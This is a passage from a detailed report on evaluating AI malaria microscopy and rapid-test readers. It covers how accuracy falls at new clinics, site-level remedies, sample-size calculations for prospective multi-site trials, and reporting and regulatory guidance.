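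PCR found 154 infections. The device detected 106 of them (69%) and the microscopists 111 (72%), so the two were about equally sensitive. The microscopists had two false positives against PCR, and the device had 115. Some of the infections both missed may have been in patients treated a week or two earlier.

The device missed one infection with about 35,000 p/µL, in which the parasites seemed to have lost their pale crescents of cytoplasm, as often happens after treatment. It also found a few light infections that the microscopists had missed, but reported much higher densities than PCR did. Rees-Channer and colleagues suspect that it was "right for the wrong reason" and had counted debris.

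The software calculates parasite counts by assuming 8,000 white cells per microlitre, but these patients averaged 5,430. Using each patient's actual white cell count raised the share of parasite counts within 25% of the microscopist's from about a third to half, WHO's requirement for level 1. Some of the device's errors in other trials may therefore have come from this assumption rather than the images.

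London was not a new site either, because the Hospital for Tropical Diseases, where most of the work took place, had supplied some of the training slides. A news release from UCLH (2023), the hospital group that ran the trial, describes the conditions as ideal. It also calls the 88% an "accuracy rate", although that figure is the sensitivity. In the release, the lead researcher, Roxanne Rees-Channer, calls the study "a promising datapoint rather than a decisive proof of fitness".

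Their paper also gives the eleven-country study's sensitivity as 91% and its specificity as 85%. The sensitivity is for all the sites, but the specificity is only for those with good slides, so the study did not find both in the same group of patients. Readers should check the original results for each site before relying on such a summary.

### Cell classifiers in another laboratory

Networks that classify single cells also lose accuracy on images from other sources. Hou and colleagues tested the slide-disjoint version of MalariaNet, trained only on the NIH cells, on two outside collections.

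| Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, new slides from the same hospital | 95.6% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
| *P. falciparum* from Lausanne | 79.5% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| *P. vivax* from a third source | 53.2% | about 96% | 18.0% |

The sensitivity in the last row follows from the accuracy and the numbers of cells. MalariaNet labelled nearly every cell as infected. A program that labelled every cell as healthy would have reached 55% accuracy. As with the EasyScan GO on dirty films, the high sensitivity is worthless because it comes from labelling too much as infected.

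The Lausanne test keeps the species the same, so it is the better measure of a change of laboratory. But the cells were also cut out differently. The NIH team cut out its own cells, while for Lausanne, Hou and colleagues used the expert's marks for the infected cells and their own program for the healthy ones. Some of the 16-point drop may reflect how the cells were framed. Hou and colleagues point out that badly cut healthy cells should have lowered specificity most, whereas sensitivity fell further. This makes their program unlikely to be the main cause, but framing could still have contributed, since it changed for the infected cells as well.

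Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, tested whole photographs, which avoids differences in how cells are cropped. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network, on thin-film photographs from the NIH and counted a photograph as positive if the network flagged at least one cell. This method correctly classified 89.2% of new NIH photographs, 66.2% of those from a hospital in another country (Hospital A), and 83.8% and 80.7% of those from two other hospitals.

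At Hospital A, the network missed more parasites, and its cell-level sensitivity fell from 79.6% to 38.8%. Cell-level accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 97.9% because almost all the cells were healthy. Guillon and colleagues explain that the network gave lower confidence scores on unfamiliar images, so real parasites scored below the fixed cut-off of 0.5. A new site can therefore cause missed infections as easily as false alarms, and developers can't tell which will happen without testing there.

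They also trained a separate network to classify photographs as coming from the NIH or Hospital A. It was right 95% of the time, so the images must contain features that differ between the two sites.

### Newer networks

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, networks that received no images from a new site still performed worse there. *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis* (Guillon, Biga and colleagues, 2025) compared YOLOv5 with YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 on images from five sites, and the newer versions transferred worse. YOLOv5's cell-level sensitivity again fell, from nearly 80% at the first site, where the team had trained the network, to under 40% at the second. *MalariAI* cites another team's finding that YOLOv12 detectors lost more than 80% of their performance on image collections they had not trained on.

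Igwezeke et al. started from a larger network, ResNet-50, pretrained on everyday photographs. After training on the NIH cells, it had an F1 score of 0.97 on held-out NIH cells and 0.58 on 2,432 phone photographs from Uganda. Its average confidence on the Ugandan images was still 95%.

This test changes the type of image as well as the site. The NIH images are single cells from thin films, and the Ugandan ones are mostly whole fields of thick film. A network trained to find parasites on thin films made 375 detections on the Ugandan images, and only 2 of them matched any of the 14,409 objects that annotators had marked.

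Simple changes to training recovered part of the loss. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of its answers, raised the Ugandan score to 0.76. The team's own method penalizes predictions that don't fit the measured brightness of parasites, and it reached 0.70. They chose the penalty's strength using results on the Ugandan images, so even 0.70 is an optimistic estimate. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

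All these networks are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how large general-purpose models that can interpret images would perform. Those models need to be tested the same way, on films from clinics that supplied no training data, with separate results for each clinic.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to reset the threshold at each site. Das and colleagues suggest updating the noise floor from a small batch of local slides. In the example above, the dirtier clinic would need a threshold of 227 false alarms per microlitre instead of 151 to bring specificity back to 90%. The higher threshold lowers sensitivity. If the network finds 70% of parasites, the estimated limit of detection rises from 167 to 251 p/µL, because parasites must stand out from more varied debris.

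A small batch also gives an uncertain threshold. If false-alarm rates follow a bell curve, a threshold set from 30 uninfected slides would give a true specificity between about 85% and 94% two times in three. Someone reliable must first confirm that the slides are negative, which is hard at clinics that want the device because they have no expert. The clinic would also have to repeat the work when the stain supplier or the technician changes. A threshold from one clinic may not suit its neighbour, as may have happened with Malaria Screener in Sudan.

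Rejecting poor slides is safer than guessing, and both devices can warn the user about them. But at Santa Clara, a rule requiring 600 white cells would have rejected 61% of the slides, and each patient whose slide is rejected needs a new film or another test. The rule also doesn't solve the whole problem, because even on slides that met it, the Autoscope did worse at Santa Clara than at San Juan. Rejection makes most sense where staff can prepare a better film while the patient waits.

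Better slides would help human readers as well as machines, but instructions alone do not produce them. All the prospective sites in the eleven-country study used the same manual and quality checks, and roughly 30% of the slides still fell short. Peru's malaria programme also has strong quality protocols. Machines that spread and stain the blood would be more consistent, but Das and colleagues describe them as expensive and rarely used for Giemsa staining. Standardized preparation alone is also not enough, since the miLab prepares its own thin films and still wrongly flagged a third of uninfected patients in Sudan. A device that needs its own stain or cartridge also can't read the hundreds of millions of ordinary slides that clinics produce each year.

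The usual way to improve accuracy at new sites is to add training slides from many places, which Das and colleagues call slow and expensive. The Autoscope software used in Peru was trained on about 150 films. The version tested in eleven countries was trained on more than 500, but its specificity at unfamiliar sites was still only 75.6%. It had better specificity and more accurate parasite counts than its predecessor in the same study, so adding slides is still worthwhile.

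Images from the new site help much more. When Guillon and colleagues (2024) added 671 photographs from Hospital A to the training set, accuracy on other patients there rose from 66.2% to 92.0%. About 200 photographs, or roughly 13 patients at that hospital's rate, gave nearly the full benefit. But accuracy did not change at the second hospital, and it rose by less than four points at the third, well within the variation between training runs.

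Retraining a network for one site can also make it less accurate at earlier ones. In their later study, Guillon and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 at each of the five sites in turn, mixing in up to 125 stored images from each earlier site. Choosing the images the network was least confident about raised average accuracy on whole photographs from 65.8% to 82.0%. However, the last two sites had only four and five test patients, and the network still flagged about a third of parasite-free photographs as positive.

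After developers have trained or tuned a system on a clinic's slides, good results there show that adaptation works, but not how well the system would do at a new clinic without adaptation. Testing the unadapted system requires a clinic whose slides the developers haven't used. If the plan is to adapt the system everywhere, the adaptation procedure also needs testing, including the number of local slides, who labels them and how often staff repeat the process.

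## Run a prospective, multi-site evaluation before clinical use

An AI system that performs well on slides from unfamiliar clinics can still fail when clinic staff use it on patients who arrive with fever. To test for this, researchers need a prospective evaluation, in which they fix the system and the protocol before enrolling new patients at several clinics.

Few studies come close to this. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* screened 3,403 papers in late 2024 and kept 22 that gave a diagnosis for each sample under conditions a primary-care laboratory could match. Twelve of the 22 used blood, and eight of those looked for malaria. The search also picked up many irrelevant papers, so 22 in 3,403 understates the share of AI microscopy research that reaches this stage. But one of the eight malaria studies tested the EasyScan GO on 35 WHO slides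 and enrolled no clinic patients, and two others had 27 and 31 samples. Only three of the eight compared both the AI system and ordinary microscopy with PCR.

### Decide who will use the system and what it would replace

The protocol should start with the intended use: the patients, the kind of clinic, the person operating the device and the decision that depends on the result. This determines the comparator, which is the test those patients would otherwise get. That is routine microscopy at a hospital with a microscopist and a rapid diagnostic test at a health post without one. WHO considers rapid tests especially useful in remote areas with little access to good microscopy.

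Health programmes buy rapid tests for well below US$1 each, according to Grand Challenges' *Technologies for Malaria Case Management and Elimination*. That price is hard to beat, so an AI reader has to offer something the tests can't, such as a parasite density or a diagnosis for patients whose parasites lack the HRP2 gene.

Expert microscopy makes a poor comparator because few patients get it. A device that does worse than two experts may still do better than the only technician at a rural clinic. Expert readings are more useful as a reference standard.

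Benin's adoption of the miLab shows why the intended use matters. In 2025, researchers tested the device on 211 children with suspected severe malaria at large university hospitals. According to Lee (2026), in *Benin enlists Korean-developed AI in nationwide battle against malaria*, the device's maker, Noul, reports a sensitivity of 98.82% and a specificity of 100% against manual microscopy, with results in under 20 minutes instead of an average of 75. One missed infection in 85, or two in about 170, would give that sensitivity.

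Most miLab studies have left out patients this ill, and Benin's first 20 devices are going to hospitals that treat severe malaria, so the evaluation suits that use. But Noul says Benin's malaria programme also recommended the device for malaria programmes in African countries generally. Those programmes include village clinics and adults with mild illness, which the evaluation did not cover. Microscopy was both the comparator and the reference standard, so the study could not have shown the miLab to be more accurate than microscopy.

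### Choose contrasting clinics and enrol everyone with fever

Researchers should pick clinics that differ in the factors most likely to reduce the system's accuracy, including who stains the films and how well, which species are common and how much malaria there is. For *AI-supported automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis*, researchers collected 2,201 samples from people with fever in Ethiopia, where *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax* are both frequent, and in Ghana, where *P. falciparum* transmission is intense. Such contrasts can reveal differences in performance, as in Ewnetu and colleagues' results from the same two countries, where the miLab was much more sensitive in Ethiopia than in Ghana.

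None of the clinics should have supplied training or tuning images. Clinic staff should prepare the films with their usual stain, because a research team that brings its own technicians will test the system on the team's films rather than the clinics'.

The number of clinics matters as well as the number of patients. If a system's true sensitivity varied between clinics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over three clinics would be uncertain by about ±11 points, however many patients each clinic enrolled. With ten clinics, the uncertainty would still be about ±6 points. A study at three or four sites can show that performance varies, but it can't precisely estimate the average for a country.

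At each clinic, staff should invite every patient with a fever in order of arrival and record those who decline. The sample then reflects the clinic's own mix of patients, unlike the sample in a case–control study such as the Sudanese miLab study by Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues. Enrolment should cover the high and low malaria seasons. If a clinic is too crowded to enrol everyone, staff can enrol every third patient, provided the researchers set the rule in advance and nobody chooses whom to skip.

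### Blind the readers and use two reference standards

For each patient, staff prepare a film for the device, a separate film for expert microscopists and a dried blood spot for PCR, all labelled with a code. The person running the device should not know the clinic's usual test result, and the microscopists should not see the device's answer. A microscopist who knows that another test was positive will probably search longer and may accept a doubtful speck as a parasite. During this stage, clinicians treat patients according to the usual test, so the device's mistakes do not affect care.

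PCR detects infections that microscopists miss, and expert microscopy shows which infections were visible on a blood film. If the PCR is quantitative, researchers can also report results separately for light and heavy infections.

Lebel, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Remoscope*, tested a device that needs no blood film against quantitative PCR and expert microscopy. Remoscope pumps fresh, unstained blood through a thin disposable cartridge while a neural network looks for *P. falciparum* in the passing red cells. A test costs about US$1 and the prototype US$2,000. The researchers ran three devices in eastern Uganda from January to September 2023, on blood from 500 people already taking part in a long-term malaria study. After removing unusable runs, they had results from 601 visits, 407 for routine monthly check-ups and 194 for fever.

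PCR detected *P. falciparum* in 68% of the samples, many of which had far too few parasites to detect with any microscope. Lebel and colleagues therefore applied the same cut-off to PCR and to the method under test, so infections below it counted as negative.

| Cut-off | Remoscope sensitivity | Remoscope specificity | Expert microscopy sensitivity | Expert microscopy specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
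| 1 p/µL | 71% | 81% | 74% | 99% |
| 95 p/µL | 83% | 96% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 p/µL | 87% | 99% | 92% | 98% |

The paper's headline figures, 83% and 96%, use the cut-off of 95 p/µL, so a person with 50 p/µL counts as uninfected. With no cut-off, Remoscope found 160 of the 226 infections identified by microscopy, or 71%.

The microscopists read each film twice, and they were more sensitive than the device at every cut-off in the table. The device had some advantages it would not have in a clinic. The researchers discarded runs spoiled by debris, air bubbles or poor focus, along with the 5% of runs that had the fewest cells, and chose the cut-offs using the study's own data. They also trained the network on a small share of images from some of the participants, though they kept those images out of the test. Lebel and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and it is a good one because they ran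 PCR on every sample and judged the quality of each run without knowing the patient's result. The next study should fix the cut-offs in advance and test the device on patients with fever at several clinics.

### Work out how many patients to enrol

The width of the confidence interval for sensitivity depends on the number of infected patients. To get an interval of ±d around an expected sensitivity Se, researchers need

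n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ d²

infected patients. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and an interval of ±5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139. If 10% of fever patients have malaria, the clinics must test about 1,390 people to find them. The 1,251 uninfected people would give an interval of about ±1.7 points for a specificity of 90%, so sensitivity determines the size of the study.

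| Target | Infected patients needed | Fever patients to test at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points, expected sensitivity 95% | 73 | 730 |
| ±5 points, expected sensitivity 90% | 139 | 1,390 |
| ±5 points, expected sensitivity 80% | 246 | 2,460 |
| ±10 points, expected sensitivity 90% | 35 | 350 |
| ±10 points below 200 p/µL, expected sensitivity 50% | 97 light infections | about 9,200 |

A team that overestimates sensitivity will enrol too few people. Lebel and colleagues assumed 90% sensitivity and calculated that they needed 139 infected patients. Microscopy identified 226, but Remoscope detected only 71% of those infections, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity is still about ±6 percentage points.

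The fourth row seems a reasonable compromise for several sites. Four clinics with 350 fever patients each would have about 35 infected patients per clinic, enough for ±10 points at each clinic and roughly ±5 points combined, before allowing for true differences between clinics. The number of infected patients will vary by chance, so the team should keep enrolling until it reaches the target number of infections. If it has to fix the total in advance, 1,600 patients would give about a 96% chance of finding at least 139 infections. It should also enroll extra patients to replace failed runs.

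Light infections need their own sample-size target. The last row assumes the mix in the eleven-country study of the EasyScan GO, where 102 of 969 infections were below 200 p/µL. At that rate, a study with 139 infected patients would include about 15 light infections, and its sensitivity estimate for them would have an interval of about ±25 points. Light infections make up a larger share when PCR is the reference standard. In Ghana, 67 of the 252 infections that Ewnetu and colleagues counted were between 20 and 200 p/µL, so about 365 infected patients would be enough to meet the target, or 3,650 people at 10% prevalence.

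Few teams can test that many people. A cheaper way to find light infections is to test the relatives and neighbours of infected patients, who often carry a few parasites without feeling ill. The evaluation team should report these people in a separate table, because adding them to the clinic patients would change the mix that consecutive enrolment was meant to preserve. Diluted cultures can also help, but they don't replace patient samples. Remoscope, for example, counted cultured parasites accurately down to 17 p/µL in undiluted blood, but its limit of detection was 95 p/µL in Uganda, where the researchers diluted the blood tenfold and each run covered about 244,000 red cells.

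Showing that a system is better than the comparator usually takes more infected patients. Both methods test the same people, so only the infections that one method finds and the other misses are informative. If p is the share of such infections and d is the difference in sensitivity, the number of infected patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²)]² ÷ d²

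Addae and colleagues' study in Kumasi included 104 infected patients. The miLab detected 15 infections that microscopy missed, and microscopy detected six that the miLab missed, so p is 21/104 and d is 9/104. With these values, the formula gives a required sample of about 210 infected patients, about twice as many as the study had.

### What 16 infected patients leave open

A reasonable-looking percentage can mean little when it comes from a small test. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Tool and a Universal Low-Cost Robotized Microscope* (Rubio Maturana, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in Barcelona of iMAGING, which adds small motors and a smartphone to an ordinary microscope. On 54 thick films from travellers and migrants, iMAGING detected 13 of the 16 infections (81%) and correctly classified 35 of the 38 uninfected samples (92%).

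The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 57% to 93% by the common Wilson method and 54% to 95% by the method the researchers used. A device that truly finds only 60% of infections would find at least 13 of 16 about one time in 15, and one that truly finds 95% would find 13 or fewer about one time in 23. A hospital might reject the first device and buy the second, but 16 infections are too few to distinguish them reliably.

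The result for light infections is even less certain. iMAGING found all nine infections above 800 p/µL and four of the seven below, and the interval for that lower detection rate runs from about 25% to 84%. The 54 samples came from only 46 people, because the researchers sampled some people both before and after treatment. Repeated samples from one person tend to give similar results, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

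Rubio Maturana and colleagues calculated their sample size for the wrong quantity. They started from the 84 patients their centre had tested in 2020, of whom 10.7% had malaria, and allowed a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The result, 54, is the number of people needed to estimate how common malaria is among those 84 patients. It can't be used to work out how precisely a study measures sensitivity. The researchers describe the test as a first step before trials in countries with malaria, and they list the small sample among its weaknesses. The test was worth doing as a first step because it showed that the device misses mainly light infections and that stain debris causes most of its false alarms.

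### Report every site separately

A very large study has the opposite problem, because its narrow interval can hide differences between sites. In *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader*, Lindblade, Ngufor and colleagues (2025) tested HealthPulse, a smartphone app that reads photographs of rapid diagnostic tests instead of blood films. In 2023, health workers at facilities in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda used and read the test strips, and study staff then photographed them. A trained panel classified each photograph as positive, negative, invalid (the strip failed to show a control line) or uninterpretable.

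The app agreed with the panel on 96.8% of 106,877 photographs pooled from four countries, with a confidence interval of ±0.1 percentage points. Its performance varied by country and by brand of strip, so its result in a fifth country could easily fall well outside that interval. The researchers also left out 3,966 photographs. If the app had been wrong on all of them, its accuracy would be 93.3%.

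The app recognized over 97% of positive strips and over 97% of negative strips, but it did much worse on the rest. Only 42.8% of the strips it called invalid were invalid, and it recognized only 0.8% of the photographs that the panel found uninterpretable. It gives a result for nearly every bad photograph, when it should ask the user to take another. Such photographs are rare, so they barely affect overall accuracy.

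The app's most serious weakness was in reading faint lines. The odds that it recognized a positive strip were 50 times lower when the line was faint (an odds ratio of 0.02). If it recognized 99% of positive strips with clear lines, it would recognize about 66% of those with faint lines, and if it recognized 98%, about 50%. A faint line still counts as positive, and some patients with confirmed malaria produce one. WHO (2025) warned users of all malaria rapid tests about faint lines after reports from several countries about several products. A ministry whose chosen brand often gives faint lines would need the results for that brand, because the pooled 96.8% would be far too high.

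The panel judged the same photographs as the app, so 96.8% measures how well the app reads strips, not how well the app and the strip together diagnose malaria. An infection that the strip missed would count as a correct negative. Testing a sample of the patients with PCR would measure this diagnostic accuracy. To decide whether the app is worth using, a ministry would also want to know whether it reads strips better than the health workers who read them first, judged against the panel's readings.

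Researchers should therefore report each site's results in a separate row. They can add a pooled figure, but they should put the range across sites next to it.

### Measure what clinicians do with the result

An accurate test helps patients only if clinicians act on the results. Suppose 1,000 people with fever visit a clinic and 100 have malaria. The clinic's microscopy has 76% sensitivity and 92% specificity, as Schultz and colleagues found in western Kenya, and an AI reader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that clinicians treat everyone who tests positive and 30% of those who test negative, because they don't trust the negative results.

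| | Microscopy | AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients who test positive | 76 | 90 |
| Infected patients treated | 83 | 93 |
| Uninfected patients who test positive | 72 | 45 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 320 | about 300 |

The AI reader cuts false positives by more than a third but unnecessary treatment by only about 6%, because most unnecessary drugs go to people with correct negative results. Lindblade and colleagues name health workers' adherence to test results as one of the concerns behind electronic readers. Patients may also leave untreated if they can't wait for a diagnosis. Five of the 22 primary-care studies in the 2026 review reported the time from sample to diagnosis, which was 20 to 40 minutes.

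Once a system has proved accurate, researchers should compare clinics that use it with clinics that don't, ideally assigning clinics to each group at random. The main outcomes should be the share of infected patients who get the right drug the same day and the share of uninfected patients who get an antimalarial. Researchers should also record how many patients return with a fever within two weeks, are admitted to hospital or die.

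A trial that measures treatment decisions can be much smaller than one that measures deaths. To detect a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of infected patients treated the same day, researchers need about 200 infected patients in each group if all patients are independent. But patients at the same clinic get similar care. With 50 infected patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs about 690 infected patients, or 14 clinics. If one infected patient in 200 died, detecting a fall to one in 250 would take about 70,000 infected patients in each group. Better treatment decisions are reasonable evidence of benefit because prompt treatment of malaria is known to save lives.

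The trial should also record costs. According to Swiss TPH's *Clinical Performance Evaluation and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of miLab platform*, information on cost, cost-effectiveness and impact is essential before African health services adopt the device widely.

### What the rules and guidelines require in 2026

Most of the guidance covers what researchers should report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developed after consulting over 240 people, adds 18 new or modified items to STARD, a standard checklist for diagnostic studies. Researchers who follow it state the intended use, the users' expertise and whether the patients formed a consecutive series. They also state whether the people reading the tests knew other results, which cut-offs they set beforehand and how they handled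 failed tests. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline with 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, covers the next stage, when clinicians first use an AI system on real patients.

These checklists make weak studies easier to spot but don't rule them out. STARD-AI includes an item for the intended sample size and how the researchers determined it. The Barcelona team could complete this item truthfully because the guideline sets no minimum number of patients or minimum accuracy.

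WHO also developed a framework with Harvard Medical School researchers, described in the school's *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices*, that covers the evidence developers need from early development to monitoring after a product is on sale. ITU (2022), published by the UN's telecommunication agency, gives an overview of regulatory ideas for AI in health, including intended use and clinical validation, but it is explicitly not guidance, a regulatory framework or policy. IMDRF, a group of medical device regulators from several countries, published a more detailed draft in April, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), with separate chapters on clinical evaluation, monitoring, real-world performance and the retirement of old systems.

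For malaria tests, the approval that matters most internationally is WHO prequalification, a quality assessment that UN agencies use when they buy diagnostics. WHO says that eligible products must be of a type its testing guidelines recommend for the disease. The process is built around rapid tests. *Malaria rapid diagnostic tests, 2nd edition* sets minimum analytical and clinical performance for them, and WHO's list of malaria applications under assessment, updated on 24 March 2026, is titled *Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests*. The three malaria products that WHO announced in April were all rapid tests. An equivalent specification for AI film readers, with a minimum sensitivity at parasite densities below 200 p/µL and a minimum specificity at every site, would give developers a clear target.

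Without such an evaluation, each country decides for itself. Benin's health ministry chose the miLab through a public tender, and its national malaria programme now includes the device. This was a purchasing decision, and it does not show other ministries that a regulator has checked the device for their clinics.

### The cost of waiting

Studies that meet all these requirements are slow, and the software changes before the results are published, so a ministry that waits for a perfect trial will always be reading about an old version. The HealthPulse and Remoscope researchers both collected their data in 2023 and published in 2025. The Sudanese study of miLab began in 2020 and was published in 2024. The version it tested could not tell species apart, but later versions can.

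Delaying clinical use also harms patients if the existing test is bad. At 100 parasites/µL, microscopists in clinics worldwide detect fewer than 30% of infections on average, according to figures that Lebel and colleagues cite. Lebel and colleagues argue that Remoscope already exceeds the average standard of care. In the example of 1,000 fever patients, the clinic's microscopy misses 24 infections and the AI reader misses ten.

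The argument holds if the AI reader is better at the clinic in question, but nobody knows that before testing it there. Lebel and colleagues compared Remoscope with experts, so its advantage over routine microscopists is an inference. The EasyScan GO had a specificity of 51.5% at the sites with poor slides. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 437 of the 900 uninfected patients in the example, compared with 72 for the microscopist.

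Evaluating a system in stages shortens the delay without skipping the prospective test. Developers first run the locked system on stored slides from clinics that gave no training data, which takes days and eliminates the worst systems. The device then runs silently beside the clinic's usual test, as described above. A clinic with 20 fever patients a day would enrol 350 in under three weeks, so even a two-season study could report within a year if the researchers published promptly. Finally, clinicians at a few sites use the results while staff continue to run the usual test as a check.

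Wider use can then also serve as the trial of treatment decisions. A ministry usually starts with fewer devices than clinics, as Benin did with its 20, so it could choose at random which clinics get them first. The clinics still waiting would be the comparison group, and the trial would not lengthen their wait.

Software updates need a faster check than a new trial. An independent group can keep the images and PCR results from the silent stage and test each new version on them within days. Developers should not see these images, because they would gradually fit the software to them. The group should also add new patients every year. The researchers should decide beforehand how many more infections a new version may miss, and how many more false alarms it may raise, before they reject it. If the camera, stain or cartridge changes, the stored images are no longer a valid test, and the researchers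 have to repeat the silent stage on new patients, though perhaps at fewer sites.

Between updates, clinics can watch the share of patients who test positive. If 10% have malaria and the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, 18% will test positive. If a new batch of stain lowers the specificity to 80%, the share rises to 27%. A real outbreak would also raise the share, so an expert should re-read a random sample of positive and negative films each month.

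Finally, the standard for adoption should be the care patients now get. The silent stage should include the clinic's own microscopist or rapid test, and before seeing the results, the ministry should decide how it would weigh missed infections against false positives. An AI reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% would find 14 more of the 100 infections than the Kenyan clinics' microscopy, but would also flag 63 more uninfected people. That is four or five unnecessary treatments for each extra infection found, which a programme might accept for children in a remote district and refuse where other causes of fever are more dangerous.
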